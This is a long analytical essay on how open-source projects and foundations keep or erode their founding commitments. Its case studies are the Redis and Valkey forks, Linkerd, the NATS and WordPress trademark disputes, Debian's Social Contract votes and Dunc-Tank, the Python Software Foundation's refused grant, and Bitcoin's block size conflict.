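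No single company controls the official releases of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and this probably explains its stability better than the reason Dmitrenko gives, that its copyright is spread across thousands of contributors. Redis had hundreds of contributors and, if DeVault is right, no single copyright owner, but its licence changed anyway. PostgreSQL's licence is permissive, as Redis's was, and companies sell their own versions of the database. Foundation ownership can give the same protection to a project that one company started, as it did when a sponsor tried to take the messaging system NATS out of its foundation.

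### Linkerd: open code without stable releases

Linkerd manages and secures the traffic between the parts of a large application. It belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, but all of its core maintainers work for Buoyant, a venture-backed company. In February 2024 Buoyant announced that the open-source project would no longer publish stable releases, the tested versions that businesses normally install. Customers would get them through Buoyant's commercial edition. Buoyant said it was earning too little from organisations that ran stable Linkerd in live systems.

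The source code kept its Apache licence, and Buoyant broke no foundation rule. Users could still build Linkerd themselves, but they would have to do the testing and maintenance that had made the stable releases useful. The foundation's ownership was a limited safeguard because it left the code open but gave the foundation no control over the work of Buoyant's employees.

Dmitrenko acknowledges widening the definition of an adverse event after the first draft to include Linkerd. Without Linkerd, the rate among all foundation projects falls from 4.7% to 2.3%, but the eighteen-fold gap stays the same because Linkerd is in neither of the groups compared. No foundation project in the sample had a licence change, which fits Dolan's 2023 claim that no project in a community-focused foundation had ever moved to a source-available licence.

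### What the forks recovered

Valkey has done better than most forks, which tend to fade soon after they begin. Visser found that 9 of the 24 earlier contributors committed no further changes to Redis in the following year, while Valkey grew from 18 contributors to 49 in about 18 months. Redis's employees now do most of the work on Redis. In 2025 Valkey averaged 80 proposed code changes a month, compared with 42 for Redis. These counts don't measure the size or quality of the changes, and Visser's employer, Percona, sells Valkey services.

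RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found a narrower gap. Valkey had committed code slightly faster than Redis in all but two months of the previous year, and its lead in active contributors was usually in single digits. RedMonk's clients at the time included Amazon, Google and Percona, but not Redis. Commit counts may also become a poorer guide to how many people are involved. In October, Pham's *ValkeyConf 2026* (2026) reported that Valkey had just had its most active quarter, partly because AI tools had sped up coding.

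Evidence of Valkey's use comes mainly from interested parties. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reported in May 2026 that Valkey's container image, a ready-to-run package, had been downloaded more than 100 million times and that tens of thousands of AWS customers had moved to the fork. The download count is a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems download the image repeatedly. The customer figure is better evidence, although AWS had a strong interest in encouraging the switch.

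Some users still avoid Redis even though it is open source again. Cloud.gov, the US government's cloud platform, stopped offering Redis for new deployments on 4 November 2026 and gave existing users until 15 January 2027 to move to Valkey. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reported that Cloud.gov cited the 2024 licence change and wanted terms it could support in the long run.

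Because the code could be forked, anyone can still get a maintained version of Redis on BSD terms, which is close to what the company promised in 2018. But a fork recovers only part of a project. *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?* (Robertson, 2026) compares seven forks and considers the name, web domain, update channel and right to relicense separately from the code. Valkey, the Redis fork, had to build a new reputation under a new name. The licences also favour Redis, because it can take code from Valkey, but Valkey cannot take AGPL code from Redis (Techzine).

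Control has moved from one company to several large ones. Valkey's *Leadership* page lists nine people on its steering committee, six of whom work for AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba or Tencent, which all sell Valkey as a service. Madelyn Olson, one of the two from AWS, chairs the committee. She told The Stack that the project was building for the "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and for contributors such as Ericsson and Verizon. This is an improvement on a single owner, since these companies compete and none can change the terms alone. But they support the BSD licence partly because it lets them sell the software without paying for it.

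DeVault's fork, Redict, had stricter licence terms than Valkey but no comparable backing from companies willing to pay programmers. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reported that DeVault ended Redict in November because it had not attracted a large enough community, and that he advised its users to move to Valkey.

A fork's organisers can still write new commitments for themselves, and other projects have done so in advance. The Ethereum Foundation, for example, has a rule against relicensing. Valkey relies on the Linux Foundation, which requires its projects to hand over their trademarks and says its nonprofit status would probably rule out a source-available licence. That safeguard is untested at Valkey because its main sponsors profit from the current terms and have had no reason to challenge them.

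## NATS and WordPress: who owns the project's name

Valkey's organisers could copy all of Redis's code, but they could not use its name. A trademark is a name or logo that shows where a product comes from, and its owner can stop others from using it in ways that mislead customers. Most users look for the name they know and install whatever its website offers, without comparing versions of the program. Whoever controls the name and the website can therefore distribute the program to them under a new licence without having to persuade them first.

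If a foundation owns a program's name, a company that wants to restrict the program has to publish its version under a different name and persuade users to switch. *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), gives the example of Grafana, a software vendor that based its product Mimir on the CNCF project Cortex, while Cortex continued at the foundation under its original name. CNCF's charter requires every project it accepts to transfer its trademark and logo to the Linux Foundation, CNCF's parent.

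### NATS: a promised transfer

NATS passes messages between programs that run on different computers. Derek Collison created it around 2010 and later founded Synadia, a venture-backed company that does most of the work on it. Synadia gave the project to CNCF in 2018. Synadia had already applied to register the NATS name and logo as trademarks, and according to CNCF, Collison promised in writing to hand them over once the foundation accepted the project.

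Major League Baseball then disputed the name, which is also a nickname of the Washington Nationals. CNCF paid for lawyers to help Synadia and turned down settlement terms that might have limited the community's use of the name. It gave Synadia the choice to either rename the open-source project and keep "NATS" as a commercial brand, or settle with the league and then transfer the trademarks. Synadia chose to settle. CNCF later reimbursed $10,000 of Synadia's registration costs, but Synadia never completed the transfer, and CNCF does not seem to have compelled it to.

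According to heise online's *Is a split imminent?*, Synadia's lawyers demanded on 27 March 2025 that CNCF hand over the project's web domain and GitHub repository. CNCF reported that they gave it two weeks to comply. Synadia also planned to release the NATS server under the Business Source License, which HashiCorp had adopted in 2023.

| Asset | Synadia's claim | CNCF's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark registrations | Synadia was still the registered owner | Collison had promised them in writing, and the charter required the transfer |
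| Domain (nats.io) | CNCF should return it to the company that created NATS | CNCF had managed it since 2018 for the whole community |
| GitHub repositories | Synadia should have sole administrative control | More than 700 other organisations had contributed to the project |

A promise to assign a trademark does not by itself change the owner, and Synadia's lawyers relied on this distinction. The Stack's *We want it back* quotes their argument that the commitment was "not an actual assignment of any rights" and was too vague to enforce. CNCF replied that Synadia had accepted the foundation's trademark policy in its membership contract. CNCF had the fairer claim because it had spent money relying on the promise, but the trademarks were still registered to Synadia.

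Synadia also had a commercial argument. Collison (2025) wrote in *Looking Ahead with Clarity and Purpose for NATS.io* that Synadia and its predecessor had funded about 97% of contributions to the server. The highest-ranked contributor who had worked for neither company was 22nd. This is compatible with CNCF's count of 700 organisations if most of them contributed very little. Collison added that as NATS became more stable and better documented, some organisations stopped paying for it even though critical systems depended on it. CNCF listed legal work, marketing and more than $90,000 of security audits among its own support, but no programmers' salaries.

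Collison denied that Synadia had ever considered "blanket relicensing". He described a plan in which a version of the server would have stayed under the open-source Apache licence, while future versions with advanced features would have carried a new licence. CNCF quoted an exit proposal in which Synadia would adopt the Business Source License for the server and keep "complete and exclusive governance". Under either account, people who went to nats.io would have found Synadia in sole charge and its newest server under a restrictive licence.

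CNCF refused to hand anything over, asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations and appealed for new maintainers. Within days of the dispute becoming public, Collison told Runtime that the damage was "not worth it for anyone" (*How Synadia's attempt to exit the CNCF by holding a trademark hostage*). Under the settlement CNCF (2025) announced on 1 May, Synadia agreed to assign both registrations to the Linux Foundation. CNCF kept the domain and the repositories, and the project stayed under the Apache licence. Synadia said it would keep maintaining NATS, and it can still build a proprietary server under a new name.

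This was the only thwarted attempt that Dmitrenko found among 105 projects. He credits CNCF's charter, but gives it too much credit, since CNCF had failed to secure the trademarks under it for seven years. It probably mattered more that CNCF held the domain and repositories, because Synadia could not redirect existing users without them. Public criticism also made a long fight harder.

The foundation kept ownership of the project's assets. The promise to transfer the trademarks remains legally untested because the parties settled before any court or the trademark office ruled on it. CNCF also never had to maintain NATS without Synadia's programmers, so it is unknown whether it could have.

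### WordPress: a gift with a licence back

WordPress is a program for building and publishing websites. Matt Mullenweg co-founded the project in 2003 and started Automattic, a company that sells WordPress hosting, in 2005. A year later he founded the WordPress Foundation, a California charity whose stated mission is "to ensure free access, in perpetuity, to the software projects we support".

Automattic originally controlled the WordPress trademark, though some contributors felt they had as much right to it. In September 2010, the company transferred it to the WordPress Foundation. Mullenweg said the name was "now fully independent from any company" and that businesses rarely give up control of such a valuable asset.

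The Foundation licensed the name back to Automattic the same day, according to the *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing by rival hosting company WP Engine that cites a US trademark office record. The licence was exclusive, so the Foundation could not grant the same rights to anyone else. It was also permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free, and it let Automattic sell sublicences. The Foundation still owned the name but had given away most of the power that ownership normally brings. WP Engine alleges that Mullenweg's announcement did not mention the licence.

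The Foundation did not own WordPress.org either. Mullenweg confirmed in September 2024 that he owned the site personally, although its moderators had told users that no one did. The site distributes the program, its updates and thousands of add-ons called plugins. WP Engine counted more than 1,500 references to it in WordPress's own code.

### The demand on WP Engine

WP Engine has hosted WordPress sites since 2010 and employs more than 1,000 people. Automattic invested in it in 2011, but by September 2024 the two companies were in open conflict. *Automattic vs. WP Engine* (Tsai, 2024) collects their letters and public statements. WP Engine wrote that Automattic's finance chief, Mark Davies, had threatened to "go to war" unless WP Engine paid a significant percentage of its revenue each year, amounting to tens of millions of dollars. The figure was 8%, according to *WP Engine claims Automattic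 planned royalty fees* (Andruszkiewicz, 2026). The term sheet that Automattic published in 2024 let WP Engine pay this share to Automattic, spend it on the salaries of employees working on WordPress's core software, or combine the two. WP Engine did not agree, and Mullenweg publicly called it a "cancer to WordPress".

Automattic argued that WP Engine made large profits from WordPress and gave little back. As the project's largest financial contributor, Automattic had reason to resent a competitor that spent less on the shared code. Mullenweg also objected that WP Engine had disabled a standard WordPress feature to save money, and that its name led customers to think it was the official provider.

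The complaint about contributions resembles the one Redis made against cloud providers, and it may well have been fair. Automattic was willing to accept work on the shared code instead of cash, which is consistent with the complaint. But one of the critics Tsai quotes noted that WordPress users aren't obliged to invest 5% in it, that other companies also gave little relative to their revenue, and that Mullenweg had thanked Google on stage despite its small pledge. Any cash would also have gone to Automattic, WP Engine's direct competitor, rather than to the Foundation.

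On 25 September Mullenweg cut off WP Engine's access to WordPress.org, so its customers could not install or update plugins in the usual way. He restored access for three days while WP Engine built its own update system. WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg on 2 October. Ten days later, according to WP Engine's *Ensuring Stability and Security*, WordPress.org took over the company's popular plugin Advanced Custom Fields and moved some users to a version called Secure Custom Fields without their consent. Although anyone could have copied the plugin's open-source code, only the owner of WordPress.org could deliver the copy to people who had installed the original.

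Some users talked about forking WordPress. They had the right to, but a fork would have needed a new name and its own plugin directory and update service.

On 10 December 2024, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, requiring Automattic to restore WP Engine's access and its control of the plugin. Automattic stressed that the judge ruled before the two sides exchanged evidence, according to TechRadar's *Court orders WordPress parent company to stop blocking WP Engine access*. Mullenweg shared a post objecting that the court was forcing an open-source maintainer to serve a user. This objection would ordinarily be strong, since nobody has a general right to free downloads from someone else's website, but it is weaker here because businesses had built on WordPress.org after hearing that it belonged to no one.

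### Who controlled the Foundation

Mullenweg has been a director of the Foundation since it began and, according to WP Engine, signed its federal tax returns for seven years. WP Engine alleges that the Foundation told California it had no contracts with any company in which a director had a financial interest, despite the licence to Automattic. At the start of 2011 the Foundation reported total assets of $14,071, all in cash, savings and investments, and did not mention the trademark.

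These are an opponent's allegations, and the trademark may be missing for an innocent reason. A charity that has licensed away its name permanently and for free may have little left to put a value on. But that would support WP Engine's larger point that the Foundation owned the name without controlling it.

In October 2025, the Foundation joined Automattic and Mullenweg in bringing trademark claims against WP Engine, which they said had "masqueraded" as a developer of WordPress, according to Law360's *WPEngine, Inc. v. Automattic Inc. et al*. A trademark owner has ordinary reasons to join such a suit, so this alone does not show that the Foundation acts on Automattic's orders. Still, the Foundation is not known to have objected to the royalty demand or the block, although its charitable mission is free access to the software.

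WP Engine published more of its evidence in February 2026, after documents were unsealed. It claims that Automattic planned to seek royalties from at least ten other hosting companies. Automattic replied that there was "nothing new here", according to TechRadar's *WP Engine-Automattic feud resurfaces with new claims of royalty fees*. If WP Engine is right, Automattic was preparing to charge much of the industry for the WordPress name, and WP Engine's low contributions were not the main reason for the demand.

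### The litigation in late 2026

Both sides have won rulings. In September 2025 the court dismissed WP Engine's claims of attempted extortion and antitrust violations but let most of the others continue, including those for defamation and interference with its business. Mullenweg celebrated the dismissal of what he called the most serious claims. The extortion claims were gone, but WP Engine could revise its antitrust claims, and a year later they survived a new attempt to dismiss them. *Automattic & Matt Mullenweg Fail To Dismiss WP Engine Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) lists seven wins for Automattic in that later ruling.

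The parties are also fighting over missing messages. In April 2026 a magistrate judge found it plausible that Mullenweg had deleted relevant documents, or let others delete them, when he had a duty to keep them. *Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (2026) reports that by October a judge was leaning against penalties because he could not see enough to conclude that anyone had destroyed evidence. The case was still pending that month.

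The antitrust case had meanwhile caused months of infighting at Automattic, according to *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026). On 9 September 2026 the board put Mullenweg on paid leave and made Davies, who had delivered the threat to WP Engine two years earlier, interim chief executive. *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days* (Dina, 2026) notes that the company gave no reason for the vote. There is therefore no basis for treating the vote as a defence of WordPress's mission.

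Mullenweg was back in charge about 33 hours later. He had said in 2024 that he controlled 84% of the company's votes. *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg* (Dina, 2026) reports that two directors resigned and that Mullenweg removed another, dismissed Davies and appointed four new directors. Mullenweg now had a seat on the charity's board, owned the website and had shown that the company's directors could not remove him.

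Automattic has kept extending its use of the WordPress name. In October 2026 it appeared on a list of applicants for new internet domain endings, as the applicant for ".wordpress", according to *Automattic Wants .wordpress. It Doesn't Own WordPress* (2026).

### Why the two foundations fared differently

At the start of 2025 the WordPress Foundation had the stronger legal position because it owned the WordPress trademark, while CNCF had only been promised the NATS one. But CNCF did not depend on Synadia, one of its more than 800 members, and CNCF's staff could fight the company without its permission. CNCF also controlled the NATS domain and repositories and had not given Synadia an exclusive licence to the name. The WordPress Foundation had given Automattic an exclusive licence, did not own WordPress.org, and had Automattic's chief executive on its board.

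Foundation ownership therefore did not keep the WordPress name independent of companies. If the licence dates from the day of the transfer, as the trademark record suggests, the promise of independence was empty from the start, and the 2024 demand only drew attention to this. That makes WordPress an imperfect example of a promise that erodes as money arrives.

The court has worked as a safeguard so far, but only provisionally and for a company that could afford to sue. WP Engine is suing over harm to its own business, and the injunction let Mullenweg keep control of WordPress.org and Automattic keep its licence. A challenge to how the Foundation has used its assets would normally have to come from California's attorney general, and that safeguard is untested.

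## Debian and the Python Software Foundation: principles tested by money

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers have developed since 1993. The project makes its own decisions but owns almost nothing directly, whereas the WordPress Foundation owned a name it barely controlled. In most countries Debian cannot hold money or property, so outside nonprofits hold them on its behalf. Originally the only one was Software in the Public Interest, a US body. The constitution published by Debian (2022) gives these nonprofits no authority over the project's decisions. About a thousand developers settle the most important questions by vote.

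### The Social Contract and the 3:1 rule

Debian's founding promises are in its Social Contract, which Bruce Perens drafted and other developers refined by email in June 1997. Debian (1997) promised to keep the system "entirely free software", to keep its bug reports public, and to put the interests of users and the free-software community first. Guidelines attached to the Contract define which licences count as free. Perens later turned these guidelines into the Open Source Definition, the standard that Redis gave up in 2024. In the Contract, Debian also agreed to host non-free programs for users who needed them, in a separate area that was not part of the system.

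The constitution did not at first explain clearly how developers could change the Contract. In October 2003 they voted 198 to 36 to make the Contract and the guidelines "Foundation Documents", which only a 3:1 majority can replace. According to Debian's *Constitutional Amendment* (2003), the purpose was to protect these texts from hasty changes as strongly as the constitution is protected. A losing proposal on the same ballot described the rule as a veto for a 25% minority.

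Each voter ranks the options on the ballot, including a default, now called "None of the above", that rejects all the others. An amendment is eliminated unless at least three times as many voters rank it above the default as below it. If several options remain, the winner is normally the one that beats each of the others head to head.

In July 2004, developers voted on restoring an earlier wording of the Contract, which required three times as many supporters as opponents. The proposal failed with 70% support, as 255 voters ranked it above the default option and 110 ranked it below (Debian, 2004). A proposal to postpone the new wording had to meet the same threshold and passed easily, with 339 supporters and 45 opponents.

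The rule counts only the people who vote, and the quorum is low, at one and a half times the square root of the number of developers. With 991 developers, as in 2022, 48 supporters could amend the Contract if no more than 16 people opposed them. It also matters that Debian's voters are its contributors. At Anthropic, by contrast, a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust meant to guard the company's mission.

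### The 2004 votes

The July ballot was a response to an April vote in which developers approved, by 174 votes to 39, what Debian's *General Resolution* (2004) called "editorial amendments" to the Contract. The old text said Debian would remain "100% free software", and the new one said "100% free". This mattered because developers disagreed about whether "software" included manuals and firmware, the code that runs inside devices such as network cards. Manufacturers often release firmware without its source code.

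Release manager Anthony Towns had been exempting documentation and firmware from Debian's free-software rules. In *Social Contract GR's Affect on sarge* (2004), he concluded that the Social Contract's new wording did not allow this, and that developers would have to remove everything that broke the rules before the next version, sarge, could come out. Important packages would lose their documentation, Debian would stop supporting many pieces of hardware, and someone would have to rewrite the installer. Towns did not expect the work to be finished that year.

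A delay would also have cost money. Companies such as Xandros and Linspire sold systems based on Debian. Ian Murdock, Debian's founder and by then the chair of a company that sold support for it, argued in *Sarge in Debian Toybox Until 2005?* that Debian had to avoid a delay. The proposal in *Call for Vote on GR 2004-004* (2004) reaffirmed the commitment to free works but warned of "grave consequences for the upcoming stable release".

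The developers voted to postpone the change until sarge was released. Manoj Srivastava's *Results for Sarge Release Schedule in view of GR 2004-003* (2004) lists 396 voters, compared with 214 in April. Many had probably believed in April that the change was only "editorial."

Debian compromised on the new promise by shipping a version containing material that the amended Contract would have excluded. But the members agreed to this openly, by more than seven to one, and the exemption was temporary. The companies that wanted a prompt release had no vote, and Debian did not depend on them for income. Ordinary users wanted the release too.

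The ballot also showed a weakness of supermajority rules, which protect the current text no matter how few people approved it. In April, 174 votes were enough to tighten the Contract, but in July, 255 were too few to reverse the change. The rule did not decide the outcome, though, because voters preferred postponement to the old wording by 257 to 122.

### Paying the release managers

In September 2006 Towns, by then the elected project leader, and his deputy Steve McIntyre helped launch Dunc-Tank, a private fund. It would pay Debian's two release managers, Steve Langasek and Andreas Barth, to work full-time for a month each. *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org* gave the goal as releasing the next version, etch, on schedule on 4 December. Hewlett-Packard and Xandros made the first donations, according to *Organization to pay Debian developers begins work*.

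The Social Contract did not forbid this, though the constitution describes developers as volunteers. Seventeen people, most of them Debian developers, objected in Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues' *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"* (2006). They accepted that companies paid their own staff to improve the parts of Debian they used. But Dunc-Tank's board consisted of the project leader, his deputy and other prominent developers, so they thought it brought an employer into Debian itself. Two people would receive $6,000 each and direct the unpaid work of nearly a thousand others. The signatories wrote that some contributors had already left and that others were doing less, including on security.

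Other critics pointed to research suggesting that payment can weaken volunteers' motivation. Byfield's *Proposal to fund Debian reveals debate about developers' motivations* described the best-known example, an Israeli day-care centre that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and the number did not return to its old level when the fines ended. Ted Ts'o, one of Dunc-Tank's backers, replied that most core developers of the Linux kernel had moved from volunteer to paid work without visible harm. This was a fair answer to the general worry about payment, but it did not address the protesters' main complaint that leaders were paying selected colleagues.

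Developers rejected a motion to recall Towns by 277 votes to 48, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2006). In a second *General Resolution* (2006) that week, they reaffirmed their support for Towns and did not object to Dunc-Tank, but stated that the scheme was not the project's decision.

Debian released etch on 8 April 2007, four months late (Debian, 2007). In an interview with Tay (2007), Towns said the number of release-critical bugs had fallen from 200 to 100 during Langasek's paid month and to between 50 and 75 during Barth's. But developers did not finish removing firmware from the kernel packages until 5 January, which delayed the installer. Towns conceded that it might have been better to pay the people doing that work. Meanwhile, opponents of the scheme had set up "Dunc-Bank", which searched for more release-critical bugs.

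Barth was happy with his own month but wrote that some productive people had "reduced their involvement drastically". Byfield's *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash* reports that when a journalist turned this into a story about sabotage, Barth disowned the story and blamed the usual serious bugs. The money evidently sped up the work it paid for but also led to the loss of some unpaid work on Debian. Nobody can say which effect was larger, because there was no comparable release without payments.

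Part of the delay came from trying to honour the stricter Contract, and the developers compromised here too. OSnews' *debian to keep leader release etch sooner* reported that they had voted to release etch without waiting for a complete solution to the firmware problem.

The protest revealed an informal safeguard. Debian's constitution obliges nobody to work, so developers who dislike a decision can do less. At most, that threat altered the scheme without stopping it, since Dunc-Tank still paid for both months as planned.

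### Firmware in the installer

In 2022 Debian's official installer still excluded non-free firmware, so a computer whose network card needed it might be unable to go online during installation. McIntyre started a vote on including the firmware. The table below uses the tallies in Debian's *General Resolution* (2022). "For" and "against" mean that a voter ranked an option above or below "None of the above".

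| Option | Amends the Contract? | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One installer, with firmware | No | 264 | 91 | Lost to option 5 |
| 2. Two installers, with the firmware version more prominent | No | 291 | 63 | Lost to option 5 |
| 3. Permit non-free installers beside the free one | No | 306 | 51 | Lost to option 5 |
| 4. Keep all official installers free | No | 135 | 197 | Failed to win a majority |
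| 5. One installer, with firmware | Yes | 289 | 63 | Won |
| 6. Two installers, with and without firmware | Yes | 311 | 42 | Lost to option 5 |

Options 5 and 6 needed a 3:1 majority, and the others needed a simple majority. Option 5 beat option 6 by only 169 votes to 163, although more people found option 6 acceptable. In a mailing-list reply, *General Resolution* (2022), Ian Jackson suggested that a different combination would have won if it had been on the ballot. It would have amended the Contract, offered both installers and recommended the one with firmware.

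The winning option added a sentence to the Contract allowing official installers to "include firmware that is otherwise not part of the Debian system". The rest of the Contract stayed the same, including the promise never to make the system require a non-free component. The installer must show users which firmware it has loaded and, where possible, let them disable it.

Debian weakened its promise. It no longer offers an official installer without non-free firmware, and users who object to such firmware now have to opt out, much as Firefox users do with Mozilla's AI features. Supporters of option 4 could reasonably argue that a system with this exception is no longer entirely free in the sense Debian meant in 1997.

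Debian's change was still not erosion as defined here, because Debian did not depend on money that it would have lost by keeping the old rule. The members also chose the more transparent route. Options 1 and 5 would have produced the same installer, but only option 5 changed the Contract to allow it, and voters preferred option 5 by 229 to 72. McIntyre had proposed option 1, but in *Firmware again* (2022) he ranked option 5 first. Redis, by contrast, overrode its licence promise without asking the contributors.

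Option 1 nevertheless exposed a gap in the 3:1 rule. It had about 2.9 supporters for every opponent, slightly too few to pass a 3:1 vote, but it needed only a simple majority because it did not change the Contract's text. Members could have changed what Debian shipped without relaxing the Contract's stricter promise. The rule protects the Contract's wording, but that wording restrains the project only as far as members insist on following it.

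The winning options in the 2003, 2004 and 2022 votes on Debian's constitution and Social Contract would also have won under simple majority rule, though the supermajority requirement may have discouraged weaker proposals. No funder is known to have sought a change to the Social Contract, so the requirement is untested as a safeguard against funders' influence.

### The grant that Python turned down

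The Python Software Foundation supports the programming language Python and runs the main public collection of Python packages. In October 2025 it gave up a two-year, $1.5 million US government grant to improve protection against malicious packages. The National Science Foundation had already recommended the project for funding.

The agency required the Foundation to affirm that it would not "operate any programs that advance or promote DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) in any of its work, including work the grant did not fund. The Foundation wrote in *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal* that it could not agree because its mission includes "the growth of a diverse and international community of Python programmers".

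The grant also carried a legal risk, because the agency could reclaim money it had already paid if it decided that the Foundation had broken the condition, as TechRadar's *Python rejects $1.5m US government grant to avoid compromising ethics* explained. The full condition referred to programmes "in violation of Federal anti-discrimination laws", so it might not have applied to lawful outreach. But the Foundation could not be sure how officials would interpret it, and might already have spent any money they reclaimed.

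*Python plan to boost software security foiled by Trump admin's anti-DEI rules* put the Foundation's annual budget at $5 million and its staff at 14. Willison (2025), who sits on the Foundation's board, put the budget at less than $6 million. The grant would have been the largest the Foundation had ever received, adding roughly 13 to 15% to its annual budget for two years.

The refusal shows that the board would give up a large sum rather than sign away part of its mission. The mission statement worked as a safeguard, but the legal risk also helped, and principle alone might not have been enough. A cautious lawyer might have advised even a board that cared nothing about diversity to refuse. A condition that didn't let the funder reclaim money would have been a better test of principle.

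Some people wanted to keep technical work separate from the dispute. One participant in the online discussion of the announcement proposed a new foundation that would only research ways to improve software and could accept such grants. Another replied that similar grant conditions would make it risky for the new foundation to work with the Python Software Foundation at all.

Within days, supporters had given the Foundation more than $157,000, including fees from 295 new members, according to Slashdot's *Python Foundation Donations Surge After Rejecting Grant*. That was about a tenth of the grant, and executive director Deb Nicholson acknowledged that it did not close the gap. In January 2026 the Foundation announced a gift from Anthropic of $1.5 million over two years, also mainly for security. Willison (2026) called this outstanding news in light of the refusal. The board could not have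 counted on such a gift in October, but in the end its decision cost the Foundation little.

### Whether the stakes were too small

A sceptic could say that both organisations kept their principles because they had little to lose, and would be mostly right about Debian's dealings with donors. Dunc-Tank planned to spend about $12,000, and Debian had no payroll to protect. Nobody offered Debian a sum comparable to Mozilla's search income.

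But Debian's small need for money is part of the explanation. Towns cited estimates that contributions to Debian were worth $40 million or more, so the project's main resource was the work of volunteers, many of whom had joined because of its principles. If Debian abandoned those principles, it could lose far more labour than a donor's money would buy. Its leaders therefore have a practical reason to keep the Contract, but only as long as the volunteers care about it. When most of them wanted firmware in the installer, Debian's dependence on volunteers favoured weakening the Contract.

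The objection is less convincing for the Python Software Foundation, because the grant was large relative to the Foundation's size. But the Foundation turned down new money, while Mozilla would have had to give up payments that already covered most of its costs. Refusing the grant delayed a project but did not require layoffs. The Foundation would face a harder test if it came to rely on a gift such as Anthropic's and the donor then attached a similar condition to renewing it.

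## Bitcoin: two disputes over growth and the founding purpose

Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs on thousands of independently operated computers, has no list of members and holds no votes, so it can't settle an argument as Debian can, by polling about a thousand known developers. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described the design in a 2008 paper, *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System*, released the software in January 2009 and withdrew from the project about two years later. The paper is the closest thing Bitcoin has to a charter. Bitcoin's users have had two serious fights over what the paper requires, first when companies wanted to process more payments and later when people began paying to store pictures and other data in the ledger.

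### How the rules change

Miners collect transactions into blocks and compete to add them to the ledger. About every ten minutes, one succeeds and earns newly issued coins plus the fees in the block. Other computers, called nodes, check each block against the rules in their own software. A node discards any block that breaks those rules, however much computing power went into it, so nobody running those rules will accept the coins the miner earned from it. Among the valid chains, a node follows the one with the most mining work behind it.

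Anyone can propose a new rule by writing a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP). Editors number and archive BIPs, but a number does not mean approval. Programmers may then add the rule to Bitcoin Core, the program that most nodes run, and each user decides whether to install the new version. Core deliberately has no automatic updates. Thirty-one contributors signed a statement calling the freedom to run any software "the network's primary safeguard against coercion" (Bitcoin Core, 2025). One of them, Anthony Towns, was Debian's leader during the Dunc-Tank dispute.

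A soft fork tightens the rules, so nodes with older software still accept the new blocks. A hard fork loosens them, so older nodes reject the new blocks and the chain splits unless everyone upgrades. Miners normally signal that they are ready for a soft fork by setting a marker in their blocks. The change takes effect once a large enough share of 2,016 consecutive blocks, about two weeks' worth, carries the marker. The threshold was usually 95%.

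Businesspeople and developers started the Bitcoin Foundation in 2012, modeled on the Linux Foundation. It paid the salary of Gavin Andresen, who had succeeded Nakamoto as lead developer. Two directors resigned early in 2014, one after an arrest and the other when Mt. Gox, the exchange he ran, collapsed. In April 2015 a newly elected director announced that the Foundation was effectively bankrupt, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began paying Andresen and two other developers. The network carried on as before because the Foundation had never had authority over its rules, and no other body has gained that authority since.

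### The block size conflict

In 2010 Nakamoto limited blocks to one million bytes (1 MB) without publicly explaining why. A simple transaction takes about 250 bytes, so a full block holds about 4,000. With one block every 600 seconds, Bitcoin could process roughly seven transactions a second. Many transactions are larger than 250 bytes, so the actual rate was lower.

By 2015 blocks were filling up, and users had to outbid one another to get their transactions into the next one. Many payment companies, exchanges and miners wanted larger blocks to keep payments cheap, and several of these businesses earned more when people made more transactions. They pointed to the words "electronic cash" in the title of the Bitcoin white paper and to a 2010 message in which Nakamoto sketched how to raise the block size limit later.

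Their opponents worried about the cost of running a node, which must download, check and store every block. Blocks of 1 MB add about 53 gigabytes a year. Andresen and another developer, Mike Hearn, proposed starting at 8 MB and doubling the limit every two years until it reached 8 gigabytes, at which point full blocks would add more than a terabyte a day. Few people could afford such a node, and everyone else would have to trust those who could. The opponents stressed the paper's aim of letting people pay each other without a financial institution, and wanted to move small payments to a second network that would settle on the blockchain only occasionally. Their side also had commercial interests, including Blockstream, a venture-backed company that employed several Core developers and sold services built around Bitcoin. Critics accused it of profiting from congestion.

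Nakamoto's remarks favoured larger blocks, and he expected specialised server farms to run the network eventually. But if only a few companies could check the ledger, users would again depend on institutions much like the banks that Bitcoin was meant to replace. Nakamoto never ranked the two aims, so each camp could accuse the other of abandoning the mission.

Core's developers offered a soft fork called Segregated Witness, or SegWit, which moved signatures into a separate part of the block and counted them at a quarter of their size. This raised practical capacity to about 2 MB. By the spring of 2017 only about a third of blocks signalled support for it.

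On 23 May 2017 Digital Currency Group, an investor in many Bitcoin businesses, published the New York Agreement. The 58 companies that signed it came from 22 countries and reported controlling 83% of mining power. They agreed to activate SegWit at a lower threshold of 80% and to double the basic block size to 2 MB by a hard fork within six months. Most Core contributors opposed the plan, which became known as SegWit2x, and ordinary users had no part in the negotiations. The agreement was the nearest Bitcoin had come to capture, because companies that handled much of its business had privately agreed to change its rules.

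Some users had already planned their own ultimatum, which supporters called a user-activated soft fork. From 1 August, nodes running a proposal called BIP 148 would reject every block that did not signal for SegWit, whatever most miners did. Only a minority of nodes ran it, but it threatened to split the chain. Miners began enforcing SegWit signalling about a week before the deadline, and SegWit took effect on 24 August. Supporters credited the ultimatum, but the New York signatories had also promised to activate SegWit, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

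A group that wanted larger blocks left on 1 August and launched Bitcoin Cash, a fork with 8 MB blocks and no SegWit. Bitcoin Cash survived, but its coins have since traded at a small fraction of bitcoin's price.

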